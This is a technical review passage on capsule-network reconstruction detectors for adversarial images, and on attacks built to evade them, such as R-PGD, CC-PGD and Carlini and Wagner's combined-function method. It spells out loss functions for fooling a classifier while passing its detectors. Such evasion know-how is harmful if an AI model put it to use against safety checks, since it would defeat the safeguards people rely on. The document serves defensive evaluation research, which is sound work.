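Earlier work on detection usually reported the true positive rate, the share of all attacked images that the detector flags. Qin and colleagues object that an attack doesn't need detecting if the classifier doesn't make the mistake the attacker wanted. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images and sends them to two systems. System A misclassifies all 100, and its detector flags 90. System B misclassifies 20, and its detector flags 60 images, including 15 of those 20. A has the better true positive rate, at 90% against 60%. But ten misclassified images go undetected in A and five in B, so B has the better undetected rate, at 5% against 10%.

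In 2018, Frosst and colleagues had reported two detection rates, one for all attacked images and one for successful attacks only. The rate for successful attacks avoids the objection about failed attacks, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeed. If $D_s$ is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags, then

$$R = S\,(1 - D_s).$$

The undetected rate can therefore be low because the classifier resists the attack, because the detector works well, or both. It is a reasonable measure of the whole system, but it can mislead about the detector unless the attack's success rate is reported too. For example, targeted FGSM on SVHN had a success rate of 22% against the capsule network and an undetected rate of 20%, so the detector caught only about one in eleven of the successful attacks.

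The undetected rate has to be reported with the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every input has an undetected rate of zero. Qin and colleagues vary the threshold and plot the undetected rate against the false positive rate. At a given false positive rate, the better detector lets fewer successful attacks through.

### Three tests on the same reconstructions

Some images are harder to reconstruct than others, so a single threshold doesn't suit them all. A threshold of 5.4 would miss an attack that raises a plain image's reconstruction error from 2 to 5, but would flag an unaltered, cluttered image with an error of 6. Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of visual similarity in colour photographs. In February 2020, Qin and colleagues kept the threshold test and added two others that need no threshold.

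The global threshold test is the original one, which flags $x$ if $d(x) > \theta$.

The local best test reconstructs the input from every class capsule in turn. It flags the input if a losing capsule gives a smaller error than the winning one:

$$\arg\min_j \lVert r(v_j) - x \rVert_2 \neq f(x).$$

All the errors in this test come from the same input, so an image that is hard to reconstruct from any capsule can still pass.

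The cycle-consistency test classifies the winning capsule's reconstruction and flags the input if the two predictions differ:

$$f(r(v_{f(x)})) \neq f(x).$$

This uses the classifier, rather than pixel distance, to compare the input with its reconstruction.

The paper's example is the picture of a 4 mentioned earlier, which a PGD attack makes the network classify as a 3. Qin (2020), in *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, gives the reconstruction error for each of the ten class capsules:

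| Class capsule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | 41 | 39 | 7 | 17 | 4 | 61 | 48 | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| Attacked image | 14 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

With the clean image, the capsule for "4" wins and has a reconstruction error of 4, the smallest of any capsule. The network also classifies that capsule's reconstruction as a "4", so the image passes the local best and cycle-consistency tests. It passes the global threshold test if the threshold is at least 4.

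After the attack, the capsule for "3" wins with an error of 10, so the global threshold test catches the attack only if the threshold is below 10. Qin and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.4, and this attack would pass the test at about half of those thresholds. Any threshold from 4 up to just under 10 separates the two images correctly.

The local best test catches the attack because the capsule for "4" has an error of 9, smaller than the 10 for the winning capsule, "3". The attack would have passed if the reconstruction from "3" had been slightly better. The attack also narrowed the range of errors across the capsules to 9 to 16, compared with 4 to 61 for the clean image. The reconstruction from "3" is no closer to the input than those from "1", "6", "7" and "9".

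The cycle-consistency test also catches a 4 that an attacker has altered to be classified as a 3, because the network classifies the reconstruction from the "3" capsule as a 4. Qin and colleagues explain that the winning capsule's reconstruction of an attacked image is often blurry or closer to the original image, so the network often doesn't assign it the target class. The test can catch an attack even when the reconstruction error is below the threshold, as may happen if the reconstruction is a faithful copy of the 4 without the attacker's perturbation, because the network can still classify that copy as a 4.

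Running all three tests on an image takes ten decoder passes and two classifier passes. The local best test needs one decoder pass for each of the ten classes, and these include the single pass that the global threshold test needs. The cycle-consistency test can reuse the winning capsule's reconstruction but needs a second pass through the classifier. This is a small, fixed amount of computation compared with the thousands of trials per image in the search-based defences.

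### Flagging on any of the three

Qin and colleagues flag an input if any of the three tests flags it, so an attack has to pass all of them. Compared with any one test at the same settings, this rule can only lower the undetected rate and can only raise the false positive rate. If $F_g$, $F_l$ and $F_c$ are the false positive rates of the global threshold, local best and cycle-consistency tests, the combined rate $F$ satisfies

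$$\max(F_g, F_l, F_c) \le F \le F_g + F_l + F_c.$$

If the global threshold test flagged 3% of clean images and the other two tests flagged 2% each, the combination would flag between 3% and 7%. It would flag 3% if the global threshold test also flagged every clean image that the other two flagged, and 7% if no two tests flagged the same clean image. If the tests were independent, it would flag 6.8%.

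Multiplying the three tests' miss rates would probably give the wrong combined miss rate, because the tests are unlikely to be independent. All of them use the winning capsule's reconstruction. If an attacker made that reconstruction match the input exactly, its error would be zero, no losing capsule could have a smaller error, and the classifier would give the copy the same label as the input, so the attack would pass all three tests. If the tests separately missed 30%, 40% and 20% of successful attacks, independence would give a combined miss rate of 2.4%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how the misses overlap.

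The combination also limits how far an engineer can reduce false alarms. Only the global threshold test has an adjustable setting, so even if the threshold is too high for that test to flag anything, the local best and cycle-consistency tests still flag some clean images. If they flag 3% between them, a combined rate of 5% leaves only two percentage points for the global threshold test, and a combined rate of 1% would require retraining the network or changing the tests. For example, the local best test could flag an input only when a losing capsule's error is smaller than the winning capsule's by some minimum margin, but the published version has no such margin.

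The false positive rate of the global threshold test depends on the threshold. For the local best and cycle-consistency tests on the finished network, Qin and colleagues plot results on SVHN but state no percentages. In a comparison with other detectors on CIFAR-10, they report a combined false positive rate of 5% for all three tests. The combination flags every image that any one test flags, so the local best and cycle-consistency tests each flagged at most 5% of the clean images in that comparison.

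Training with the cycle-consistency loss lowered the test's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.46% to 5% or less. In the example with a million inputs, that reduces false alarms from about 334,000 to at most about 50,000.

A combined false-alarm rate of 5% also reduces the number of correct answers that the system delivers. The network classifies 92.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. If every false alarm fell on one of those images, 87.6% of clean images would be both correctly classified and unflagged. The true share is higher if some false alarms fall on images that the network misclassified.

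The additional false alarms are worth accepting only if lowering the threshold on the global test alone would not catch as many attacks. On SVHN, Qin and colleagues found that the combination had a lower undetected rate than any single test at the same false positive rate, for every attack they tried. They also found that the cycle-consistency test was the most effective single test against ordinary attacks at low false positive rates, but that the local best test did better against an attack designed to evade the detector.

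## Testing with ordinary attacks, corruptions and attacks aimed at the detector

The mildest tests use attacks aimed only at the classifier. In 2018, Frosst and colleagues began with black-box FGSM images. All three detectors reliably caught the images that fooled the classifier and also flagged altered images that the classifier still labeled correctly. White-box BIM attacks were harder to catch. All three detectors caught some of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on SVHN only the capsule network's detector did.

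### Attacks that ignore the detector

Frosst and colleagues published these results as curves, and Qin and colleagues gave exact rates a year later. Their PGD attack takes steps of 0.01 and may change a pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets. It runs for 1,000 steps on MNIST, 500 on Fashion-MNIST and 200 on SVHN. For targeted attacks they picked the target at random from the wrong classes, and they set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. Each cell gives the success rate and then the undetected rate, in per cent:

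| Dataset | Model | PGD, targeted | PGD, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | CapsNet | 86 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 2 | 100 / 19 |
| MNIST | CNN+CR | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 28 |
| MNIST | CNN+R | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 47 | 100 / 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CapsNet | 55 / 10 | 87 / 51 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+CR | 89 / 28 | 100 / 24 | 87 / 37 | 100 / 72 |
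| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+R | 98 / 19 | 100 / 34 | 99 / 81 | 100 / 87 |
| SVHN | CapsNet | 84 / 46 | 99 / 68 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 94 |
| SVHN | CNN+CR | 99 / 90 | 100 / 89 | 99 / 93 | 100 / 90 |
| SVHN | CNN+R | 100 / 86 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 95 |

On MNIST, PGD usually fools all three classifiers, but its undetected rate is zero for all of them. This may be partly because the noise is large. If an attack moved all 784 pixels by 0.3, the Euclidean distance between the attacked image and the original would be $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. The real distance is smaller because a black pixel can't get darker. A decoder that has learned to draw clean digits can't reproduce this noise, so the noise adds to the reconstruction error whichever class the network predicts. CNN+R also caught every PGD attack, although its decoder doesn't use the predicted class, so the perfect scores are weak evidence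 for class-conditional reconstruction.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a better test of the detector because it looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) fooled an unprotected MNIST network with a mean distance of only 2.05. Because the perturbations are so small, the three models differ in how well they detect them. In targeted attacks, the undetected rate was 2% for CapsNet, 8% for CNN+CR and 47% for CNN+R.

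MNIST can also make a detector look better than it is, because the border pixels of a natural digit are almost always exactly zero, while typical attacks leave them slightly above zero. Carlini and Wagner found that a detector using principal component analysis, which describes each image by its main directions of variation, worked on MNIST for this reason. It failed on CIFAR-10, where that difference disappears. A decoder trained on MNIST also learns to produce black borders, so the reconstruction detectors may work there partly for the same reason.

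The capsule network's advantage on SVHN is clearest for targeted PGD, where 46% of attacks on it went undetected, compared with 90% for CNN+CR and 86% for CNN+R. Its detector flagged about 45% of the successful attacks, while CNN+CR's flagged 9%. All three detectors were close to useless against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Qin and colleagues blame the Euclidean distance, which suits colour photographs poorly.

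In Qin and colleagues' tests with ordinary attacks, the capsule network (CapsNet) had the lowest undetected rate in 15 of the 24 combinations of dataset, attack and goal, and tied with the convolutional networks at zero in six. It did not have the lowest rate in the other three, all untargeted attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD went undetected in 51% of cases for CapsNet, but in only 24% for CNN+CR and 34% for CNN+R, and the rates for BIM were almost the same. On SVHN, the Carlini-Wagner attack got past CapsNet slightly more often than CNN+CR. Qin and colleagues write in their abstract that capsule networks always performed better than convolutional ones, but the main text has the more accurate "almost always".

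The Fashion-MNIST exception is large, and Qin and colleagues don't explain it. It may arise because an untargeted attack can push an image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, which for a shirt may be "T-shirt". The "T-shirt" capsule could reconstruct a shirt fairly well, so the error would stay below the threshold. A randomly chosen target class is usually a less similar garment, and CapsNet's undetected rate for targeted PGD was only 10%.

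### Corrupted digits and black-box attacks

Images can also mislead a classifier without an attacker. Corrupted MNIST, which Mu and Gilmer published in 2019, contains test digits with changes such as fog, blur or stray lines. People can still read them, but many MNIST classifiers can't. Qin and colleagues ran their three models on 17 such corruptions. These are five of them, with the share of digits that each network misclassified and then the share that it both misclassified and failed to flag, in per cent:

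| Corruption | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | 92.0 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 32.6 | 73.4 / 49.4 |
| Fog | 83.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 0.5 | 65.6 / 0.1 |
| Frost | 70.6 / 0.0 | 37.6 / 0.0 | 36.2 / 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3 / 4.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 8.9 / 6.4 |
| Rotation | 6.5 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 1.6 | 6.5 / 3.4 |

The models differ most on low-contrast digits. Out of 1,000 such digits, the capsule network would misclassify 920, and its detector would flag all 920. CNN+CR would misclassify 720, and its detector would miss 326 of those. The capsule network is safer if a person looks at the flagged images, but it is less useful because it gives at most 80 correct answers, compared with up to 280 for CNN+CR. It was also the worst classifier under fog and frost. Its low undetected rates on these images come from the detector, not from better classification.

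Blur was the hardest corruption for CapsNet's detector, which missed about 40% of the misclassified blurred digits. Decoders trained on squared error tend to produce soft edges, so a blurred digit may be closer to its reconstruction than a sharp one would be. The undetected rate also doesn't count corrupted digits that the network classified correctly but the detector flagged, and there could be many of these with corruptions such as heavy noise.

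Qin and colleagues tested black-box attacks on MNIST by generating images on a separate substitute model for each classifier. Targeted PGD images fooled CapsNet 1.5% of the time, CNN+CR 7.8% and CNN+R 7.4%. Untargeted PGD images fooled them 8.5%, 32.6% and 27.6% of the time, respectively. All three detectors caught every successful attack.

Hinton and colleagues had found no noticeable advantage for capsules against black-box images. But here the attacker's substitute for CapsNet was also a capsule network, so the low success rate shows that PGD images transfer poorly from one capsule network to another. An attacker might do better with a different kind of substitute.

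### How attackers broke earlier detectors

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it as well as the classifier. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers this way, and all ten detectors failed. Besides white-box and black-box attackers, they considered a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector.

Their method turns the classifier and the detector into a single function. Suppose that the classifier gives class $i$ the score $Z_F(x)_i$, and that a detector network gives a score $Z_D(x)$ that is positive when it takes the image for an attack. Carlini and Wagner add an extra class, number $N+1$, that stands for "adversarial":

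$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

If the highest class score is 10 and $Z_D(x)$ is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins, so the combined system rejects the image. If $Z_D(x)$ is −0.3, the extra class scores 7 and loses. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on $G$ targeting one of the normal classes, and any image that succeeds has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

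A detector by Gong, Wang and Ku caught 98% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST that ignored it, but an attack aimed at the detector succeeded every time. The mean perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another detector, by Metzen and colleagues, used the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM on CIFAR-10. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger Carlini-Wagner attacks that ignored the detector, at a false positive rate of 28%. An attack aimed at the detector defeated it completely.

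A detector can look fairly robust when the attack against it optimises a poorly chosen objective. One of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random units switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it through the combined function $G$, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then dropped $G$ and looked for images that many randomly thinned networks would all assign to the target class. That attack succeeded 98% of the time.

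In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet, an autoencoder defence, without knowing its parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that passed all 32 and still fooled the classifier. They set their copies to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the share that the real defence rejected, so that the images they found would pass the real defence with some margin. The images defeated the real MagNet in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

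### The reconstructive attack

In 2018, Frosst and colleagues attacked their own detector with a version of BIM modified to lower the reconstruction error as well as raise the score of the target class. The attack got past the detector on SVHN, but it changed the predictions much less often than ordinary BIM did, especially for the capsule network. On Fashion-MNIST, it never got CapsNet to classify a shoe as trousers. They ran the attack for up to 100 steps of 0.01, enough to turn a black pixel white, so the resulting images could be far from the originals.

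Qin and colleagues built a stronger version on PGD, called R-PGD, and restored the fixed bounds. Each iteration has two stages. In an untargeted attack, the first stage changes the perturbation $\delta$ to increase the classification loss:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{net}(f(x+\delta), y))\big).$$

The second stage then changes it to reduce the reconstruction error:

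$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \lVert r(v_{f(x+\delta)}) - (x+\delta)\rVert_2)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon$ keeps every pixel's change within the bound. A targeted attack instead increases the target class's probability and reduces that class's reconstruction error.

The weight $\beta$ divides each iteration between the two objectives. With $c = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.75$, the first stage moves each pixel by 0.0075 towards a misclassification, and the second moves it by 0.0025 towards a smaller reconstruction error. A pixel moves by 0.01 in total if the two directions agree and by 0.005 if they conflict. At $\beta = 1$ the attack is ordinary PGD, which ignores the detector, and at $\beta = 0$ it no longer pushes the image towards a misclassification.

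A success rate or an undetected rate for this attack therefore means little without knowing how the attacker chose $\beta$. Qin and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and dataset and reported the worst undetected rate they found. They also tried putting both objectives into a single loss for targeted attacks, but the two-stage version was stronger. These are the results for R-PGD at a false positive rate of 5%, again as success and undetected rates in per cent:

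| Dataset | Goal | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Targeted | 50.7 / 33.7 | 98.6 / 68.1 | 95.5 / 71.2 |
| MNIST | Untargeted | 88.1 / 37.9 | 99.4 / 87.7 | 95.1 / 70.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Targeted | 53.7 / 29.8 | 78.1 / 72.0 | 94.6 / 88.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Untargeted | 84.9 / 75.5 | 91.5 / 86.0 | 98.9 / 90.0 |
| SVHN | Targeted | 82.0 / 79.2 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.5 / 99.3 |
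| SVHN | Untargeted | 98.9 / 97.5 | 99.9 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 99.9 |

The figures for targeted attacks on CNN+CR with Fashion-MNIST come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 89.8 and 84.4, but the appendix lists those numbers for an untargeted BIM version of the attack on the same model, so the main text's figures are probably a copying error. CapsNet has the lower undetected rate with either set of figures.

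On MNIST, a third of the targeted attacks aimed at the detector fooled the capsule network and went undetected, whereas ordinary PGD had an undetected rate of zero. CapsNet still did much better than the two CNNs, mainly because the targeted attacks reached their target class only half as often as they did on the CNNs. Its detector made a smaller difference, flagging 34% of the successful targeted attacks, compared with 31% for CNN+CR and 25% for CNN+R. The detector did better against untargeted attacks on MNIST, where it flagged 57% of the successful ones on CapsNet but only 12% on CNN+CR.

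On SVHN, the detector caught only about 3% of the successful targeted attacks on CapsNet and even fewer on the CNNs. CapsNet had a lower undetected rate than CNN+CR (79.2% against 97.9%) almost entirely because its classifier was harder to fool.

When the attacker also tried to avoid detection, the targeted success rate against the capsule network fell from 86% to 50.7% on MNIST, but only from 55% to 53.7% on Fashion-MNIST and from 84% to 82.0% on SVHN. Qin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants to avoid detection must accept a much lower success rate. The capsule network's results support this conclusion on MNIST but barely support it on the two harder datasets.

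For CNN+CR on MNIST, targeted success rose from 95% to 98.6%. An attack with an additional objective shouldn't beat one that only has to fool the classifier. The most likely explanation is that ordinary PGD missed some misclassifications within the bound, even after 1,000 steps. The error is small here, but some of the other success rates may also be too low.

Testing only with a weak attack can make a detector look more reliable than it is. Targeted attacks using FGSM, the one-step version of PGD, had an undetected rate of 0.3% against CapsNet on MNIST, compared with 33.7% for R-PGD against the same detector.

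Class conditioning also helps less consistently than the capsule results suggest. Masking helped the CNN against targeted R-PGD, most of all on Fashion-MNIST, where the undetected rate was 72.0% for CNN+CR and 88.4% for the unmasked CNN+R. But CNN+R did better against untargeted R-PGD on MNIST, with an undetected rate of 70.5%, compared with 87.7% for CNN+CR. CNN+R also did better on MNIST under black-box R-PGD, where the attacker had only a substitute model. The targeted undetected rates were 1.0% for CapsNet, 11.0% for CNN+CR and 4.8% for CNN+R, and the untargeted rates were 2.4%, 24.9% and 8.9%. The evidence for masking is more consistent in capsule networks. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues compared their capsule network with a version whose decoder received all the capsules, and the unmasked version missed more attacks at every comparable false positive rate.

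### Attacking all three tests at once

The 2020 detector, which combines the global threshold, local best and cycle-consistency tests, needs an attack that can pass all three. Qin and colleagues kept the two-stage design and called their attack CC-PGD. The first stage is an ordinary targeted PGD step. The second reduces a loss with one term for each test:

$$\ell_r(x') = \alpha_1 \lVert r(v_{f(x')}) - x' \rVert_2 \;-\; \frac{\alpha_2}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq f(x')} \lVert r(v_k) - x' \rVert_2 \;+\; \alpha_3\, \ell_{net}\big(f(r(v_{f(x')})),\, f(x')\big).$$

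The first term makes the winning capsule's reconstruction closer to the image. The second makes the reconstructions from the $n-1$ losing capsules worse, and the third makes the classifier give the reconstruction the same label as the image.

The best weights Qin and colleagues found were 1, 0 and 20. The zero means that the final attack does not directly target the local best test, because giving that test any positive weight made the attack weaker overall. They suggest that the objectives conflict because all the reconstructions use the same background capsules.

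The form of the loss term may also be at fault. The local best test compares the winning capsule only with the best losing one, but the loss averages over all the losing capsules. For the attacked 4 whose ten reconstruction errors appeared earlier, only the capsule for "4", with an error of 9, kept the attack from passing the test. Most of the average came from capsules with errors of 10 to 16, which did not affect the result. An attack that targets only the smallest losing error might work better, and Carlini and Wagner's experience with the randomised detector is a reason to try it.

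The experiments allow a change of 16/255 per pixel on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The SVHN bound is about 0.063, which is stricter than the 0.1 in the 2019 tests, so the two sets of SVHN results aren't directly comparable. All attacks are targeted. EAD is an attack that keeps down the sum of the absolute pixel changes. These are the success rates against the classifier, before any detection:

| Attack | SVHN, white-box | SVHN, black-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box |
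| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAD | 100.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 6.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.6% | 1.7% | 78.0% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 96.0% | 28.7% | 49.3% | 15.5% |
| CC-PGD | 69.0% | 37.0% | 46.8% | 12.9% |

Fewer than 10% of ordinary white-box PGD attacks on SVHN went undetected at a low false positive rate, and the three tests caught about nine in ten of the successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, around 22% of attacks succeeded and went undetected at the lowest false positive rate, which is nearly half of the successful attacks.

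CC-PGD did better against the detector on both datasets, but the attacker's success rate fell from 96.0% to 69.0% on SVHN and only from 49.3% to 46.8% on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues plot the undetected rate on SVHN without stating it, but it can't be higher than 69.0%. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%, 28.9% of the CC-PGD attacks fooled the network and passed all three tests.

Qin and colleagues compare the 28.9% with the undetected rates of two other detectors at the same bound and false positive rate. The rate was 97.8% for a statistical test by Roth and colleagues and 98.4% for a classifier-based detector by Hosseini and colleagues, each facing an attack aimed at it. Against ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks, these two detectors did better than the three tests, with undetected rates of 0.1% and 0.0% compared with 4.6%.

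Most of this impressive gap comes from the capsule network being harder to fool, not from detection. CC-PGD fooled it in 46.8% of cases, while the attacks on the other two systems fooled the classifier almost every time. The undetected rate would therefore have been 46.8% even with the detector switched off. The three tests lowered that rate by 18 percentage points, and 62% of the successful attacks still went undetected.

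The same caution applies to black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues report that at most about 13% of attacks of any kind went undetected, and take this as evidence of successful detection. But only PGD and CC-PGD had success rates that high, at 15.5% and 12.9%. Whichever of them produced the 13%, the detector missed more than four fifths of that attack's successes at that setting. The undetected rate was low mainly because the attacks transferred poorly. On SVHN, CC-PGD transferred better than ordinary PGD, at 37.0% against 28.7%, perhaps because an image that gets past the detector has to contain more of the target digit.

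The very low black-box rates for the Carlini-Wagner attack are less impressive than they look, because an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation stops just across the substitute's decision boundary, and another network's boundary will be slightly elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that requiring more confident misclassifications gets around this. Doing so raised transfer from 84% to 98% against one of the ten detectors.

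### What current practice would add

Much of Qin and colleagues' testing follows Carlini and Wagner's 2017 advice. They used strong iterative attacks, attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it, went beyond MNIST and plotted undetected rates against false positive rates. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats similar but more detailed advice from a 2019 checklist, whose items include adapting attacks to the defence, using several kinds of attack and checking that each has converged. The 2026 paper describes AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, as a popular way to follow part of this advice. Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD, one looks for small perturbations, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

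AutoAttack targets the classifier, so it doesn't properly test a detector on its own. *GraphRectify* (2026) therefore uses attacks that try to cause misclassification and evade detection at the same time for its final evaluation. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) starts from AutoAttack's images and refines each one with 80 steps of PGD aimed at the detector. This detector is a second network, the verifier, which rejects a prediction if it assigns the predicted class too little probability.

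At the usual bound of 8/255 and a false positive rate of about 5%, the verifier's bypass rate, the share of successful attacks it accepts, was 57% on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Four simpler detectors, each facing an attack aimed at its own score, had bypass rates of 97% to 100%. The corresponding rate for the three capsule tests on CIFAR-10 was 62%, as given above. The classifiers and attacks differ too much to rank the two systems, but the capsule detector's result is roughly in line with that of the recent verifier. The capsule detector also used no adversarial images in training, whereas the verifier depends on them and had a bypass rate of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 when trained without them.

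The verifier did far worse when the attacker limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of the largest change to a pixel. A Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the detector, with an $L_2$ limit of 3.0, had bypass rates of 96% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. That limit is large, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of only 1.7. Still, Qin and colleagues never ran a detector-aware Carlini-Wagner attack, although the ordinary version was the hardest attack to detect in their 2019 tests. A Carlini-Wagner attack that also minimises the reconstruction error is the most obvious experiment missing from the capsule work.

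Attack success rates also need checking, because an attack can fail when gradients are unhelpful, making a weak defence look strong. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's targeted attacks fooled their ordinary classifiers at least 96% of the time. PGD at the same bound fooled the 2020 capsule network on CIFAR-10 in 49.3% of cases. The Carlini-Wagner attack's 78.0% success rate is more worrying, because that attack has no preset bound and could in principle turn any image into a member of the target class. Its failures suggest that the search sometimes got stuck.

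Qin and colleagues checked their attack and found that PGD's success rate levelled off after about 200 steps and reached 100% once the bound exceeded 50/255. This rules out a badly broken attack, but the success rate can also level off because the search is stuck. Square Attack, or PGD with several random restarts, would help to show whether the capsule network is harder to fool or only harder to attack by following gradients.

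Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained each system three times, and the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of three percentage points. Qin and colleagues give only single figures. Variation of that size wouldn't close the gap between CapsNet and the CNNs on MNIST, but it could easily change the ranking on SVHN, where the untargeted undetected rates are 97.5%, 99.5% and 99.9%.

Carlini and Wagner also asked for detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% reduced the verifier's detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 39% to 22%.

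Finally, outsiders need to be able to attack the system. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models try to break published defences, gives each attacker the paper, the source code, a working implementation, the perturbation bound and 1,000 images. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested from their descriptions because the code wasn't public.

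## Checking whether undetected attack images still look like their original class

An undetected rate counts every attacked image that fools the classifier and passes the detector as a failure. This is only fair if people still see the original class in the image. Suppose an attacker starts from a photograph of a 0, aims for "8", and changes the photograph so much that people read an 8 too. The network's answer now matches theirs, so the detector has no mistake to catch. Qin and colleagues argued in 2019 that a detector that passes such an image is "arguably behaving correctly", and in 2020 they called such an attack deflected.

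If $R$ is the undetected rate and $q$ is the share of undetected images that people assign to the target class, the rate of real failures is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} = R\,(1 - q).$$

An image that people can't recognize, or that they assign to a third class, still counts as a failure because the network gives it a class that people don't see in it.

A deflected attack can still cause harm, even though the classifier isn't at fault. If someone alters a photograph of house number 10 so that it reads 18, a parcel sent using that photograph still goes to the wrong house. A better classifier wouldn't help, because a person would also read the number as 18.

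A reconstruction detector should push attackers in this direction. Let $r$ be the reconstruction of an attacked image $x'$ from the target capsule. To pass the threshold test, $x'$ must lie within $\theta$ of $r$. It must also lie within $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ of the original image $x$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. Together these give

$$\lVert r - x \rVert_2 \le \lVert r - x' \rVert_2 + \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \theta + \epsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

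An SVHN image has 3,072 values, so at the 2020 bound of 16/255 the last term is 3.5. The attacker therefore needs the "8" capsule to yield a picture already fairly close to the photograph of the 0. This is easier if the two classes look alike or if the photograph is faint. If the decoder produces only convincing 8s and the threshold is low, any image that passes must look roughly like an 8.

The decoder is the weak point. In the earlier example of a 4 altered so that the network would classify it as a 3, the network classified the decoder's reconstruction from the "3" capsule as a 4. An attacked image close to such a reconstruction could pass the threshold test without looking like a 3.

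### Zeros, trousers and shoes

The first evidence came from inspecting the attack images by eye. Frosst and colleagues took ten random SVHN images and ran 100 steps of their reconstruction-aware BIM attack on each, with "0" as the target. They write that several of the results look like 0s, although in their discussion section they make the stronger claim that this "typically" happens. On Fashion-MNIST, the target was trousers. The images that fooled the capsule network looked like trousers, unlike those that fooled the two CNNs. No attack on the capsule network turned a shoe into trousers.

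This attack could turn a black pixel white, so the attacker could replace the original image with a drawing of a 0. It is therefore not very surprising that some results look like 0s. The difference between the networks on Fashion-MNIST is more informative, because the attacker had the same freedom against the CNNs and could fool them without making the image look like trousers.

The result for shoes is probably due to a failure of the attack rather than strong resistance to it. The capsule network classifies about 90% of clean Fashion-MNIST images correctly, so there must be many pictures of trousers that it accepts. If pixels can take any value, the attacker could produce any of those pictures, but the attack didn't find them. Frosst and colleagues write that avoiding detection often makes the desired misclassification "impossible", but it would be safer to say that it was too hard for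 this attack.

### Success rates by pair of classes

In the 2019 paper, Qin and colleagues went back to a fixed bound of 25/255 and tested which misclassifications an attacker can cause. They would rather have a network that mistakes a shirt for a T-shirt than one that mistakes a bag for a sweater, since people could make the first mistake too. They ran the targeted R-PGD attack on Fashion-MNIST and plotted its success rate for each pair of source and target class. The capsule network's rates varied widely between pairs and were high where the two garments look alike, while the two CNNs' rates varied much less and hardly depended on similarity.

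Part of this difference follows from the average success rates. At nearly the same bound, targeted R-PGD succeeded on average 53.7% of the time against the capsule network and 94.6% against CNN+R. Ten classes give 90 pairs. With an average of 94.6%, at most four pairs could have a success rate of zero, whereas an average of 53.7% allows up to 41. Most of CNN+R's rates therefore had to be high, whatever features it uses. CNN+CR's rates, which averaged 78.1%, could vary more. It would be fairer to lower the bound for each CNN until its average also fell to about 54%, and then check whether the attacks that still succeed are between similar classes.

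Nobody measured visual similarity either. The 2019 paper calls success "highly related" to it, and Qin's dissertation goes further, calling it "proportional", but both rely on the reader to judge which garments look alike. One possible measure was how often people confuse each pair of classes at a glance. The pattern is plausible for the capsule network, and the inequality above predicts something like it, but the evidence that CNNs lack this pattern is weaker than it looks in the plots.

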